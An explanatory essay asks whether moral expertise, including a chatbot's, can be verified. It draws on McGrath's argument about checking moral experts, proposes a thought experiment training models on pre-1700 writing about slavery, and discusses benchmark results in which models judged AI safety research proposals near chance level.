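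Anyone can check a forecast of rain by looking outside, but there is no equivalent check on whether a nurse should tell a frightened patient a comforting lie. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that people lack the independent access to moral facts that they would need to find out who is reliable about them. To check a supposed moral expert, people have to compare the expert's verdicts with their own moral judgements, which they were hoping the expert would improve.

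A user might ask a chatbot 100 moral questions whose answers seem obvious, and agree with it on 98 of them. This is a good record, but a chatbot that had only learned what people like the user believe would do just as well. In the other two cases, the user can't tell from the record whether the chatbot made a mistake or noticed something the user missed. The evidence is stronger for questions the user needed no help with than for disputed ones.

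McGrath argues that moral experts are hard to identify, not that they don't exist. People do sometimes become confident that an earlier moral view was wrong, as most now are about slavery. In principle, researchers could use such cases to test AI. They could train models of different sizes only on writing from before 1700 and ask them whether slavery was acceptable. If the more capable models condemned it far more often than the writers did, that would be some evidence that capability can lead to moral insight, not just better imitation. This evidence would still rest on a present-day moral judgement, though one very few people doubt. The answers would also show only what the models had worked out, not what they would do.

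Judging research proposals falls between proving theorems and answering moral questions, because experts have relevant knowledge but can't quickly check a verdict. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of plans for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. They scored near or below chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra was among those below.

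With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. The newer models' low scores may also be partly due to chance. But the scores showed no sign of the large gains that models made in mathematics over the same period. Skill at problems with checkable answers does not seem to have carried over to this kind of judgement.

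The experts' labels might be wrong, and a model that disagrees with them might have better taste. The labels alone can't rule this out. In research, someone can check, though slowly, by carrying out both proposals and seeing which one works. But if the nurse follows the chatbot's advice and tells the patient the truth, she may learn whether the patient was upset or grateful and still have to decide for herself how much that matters.
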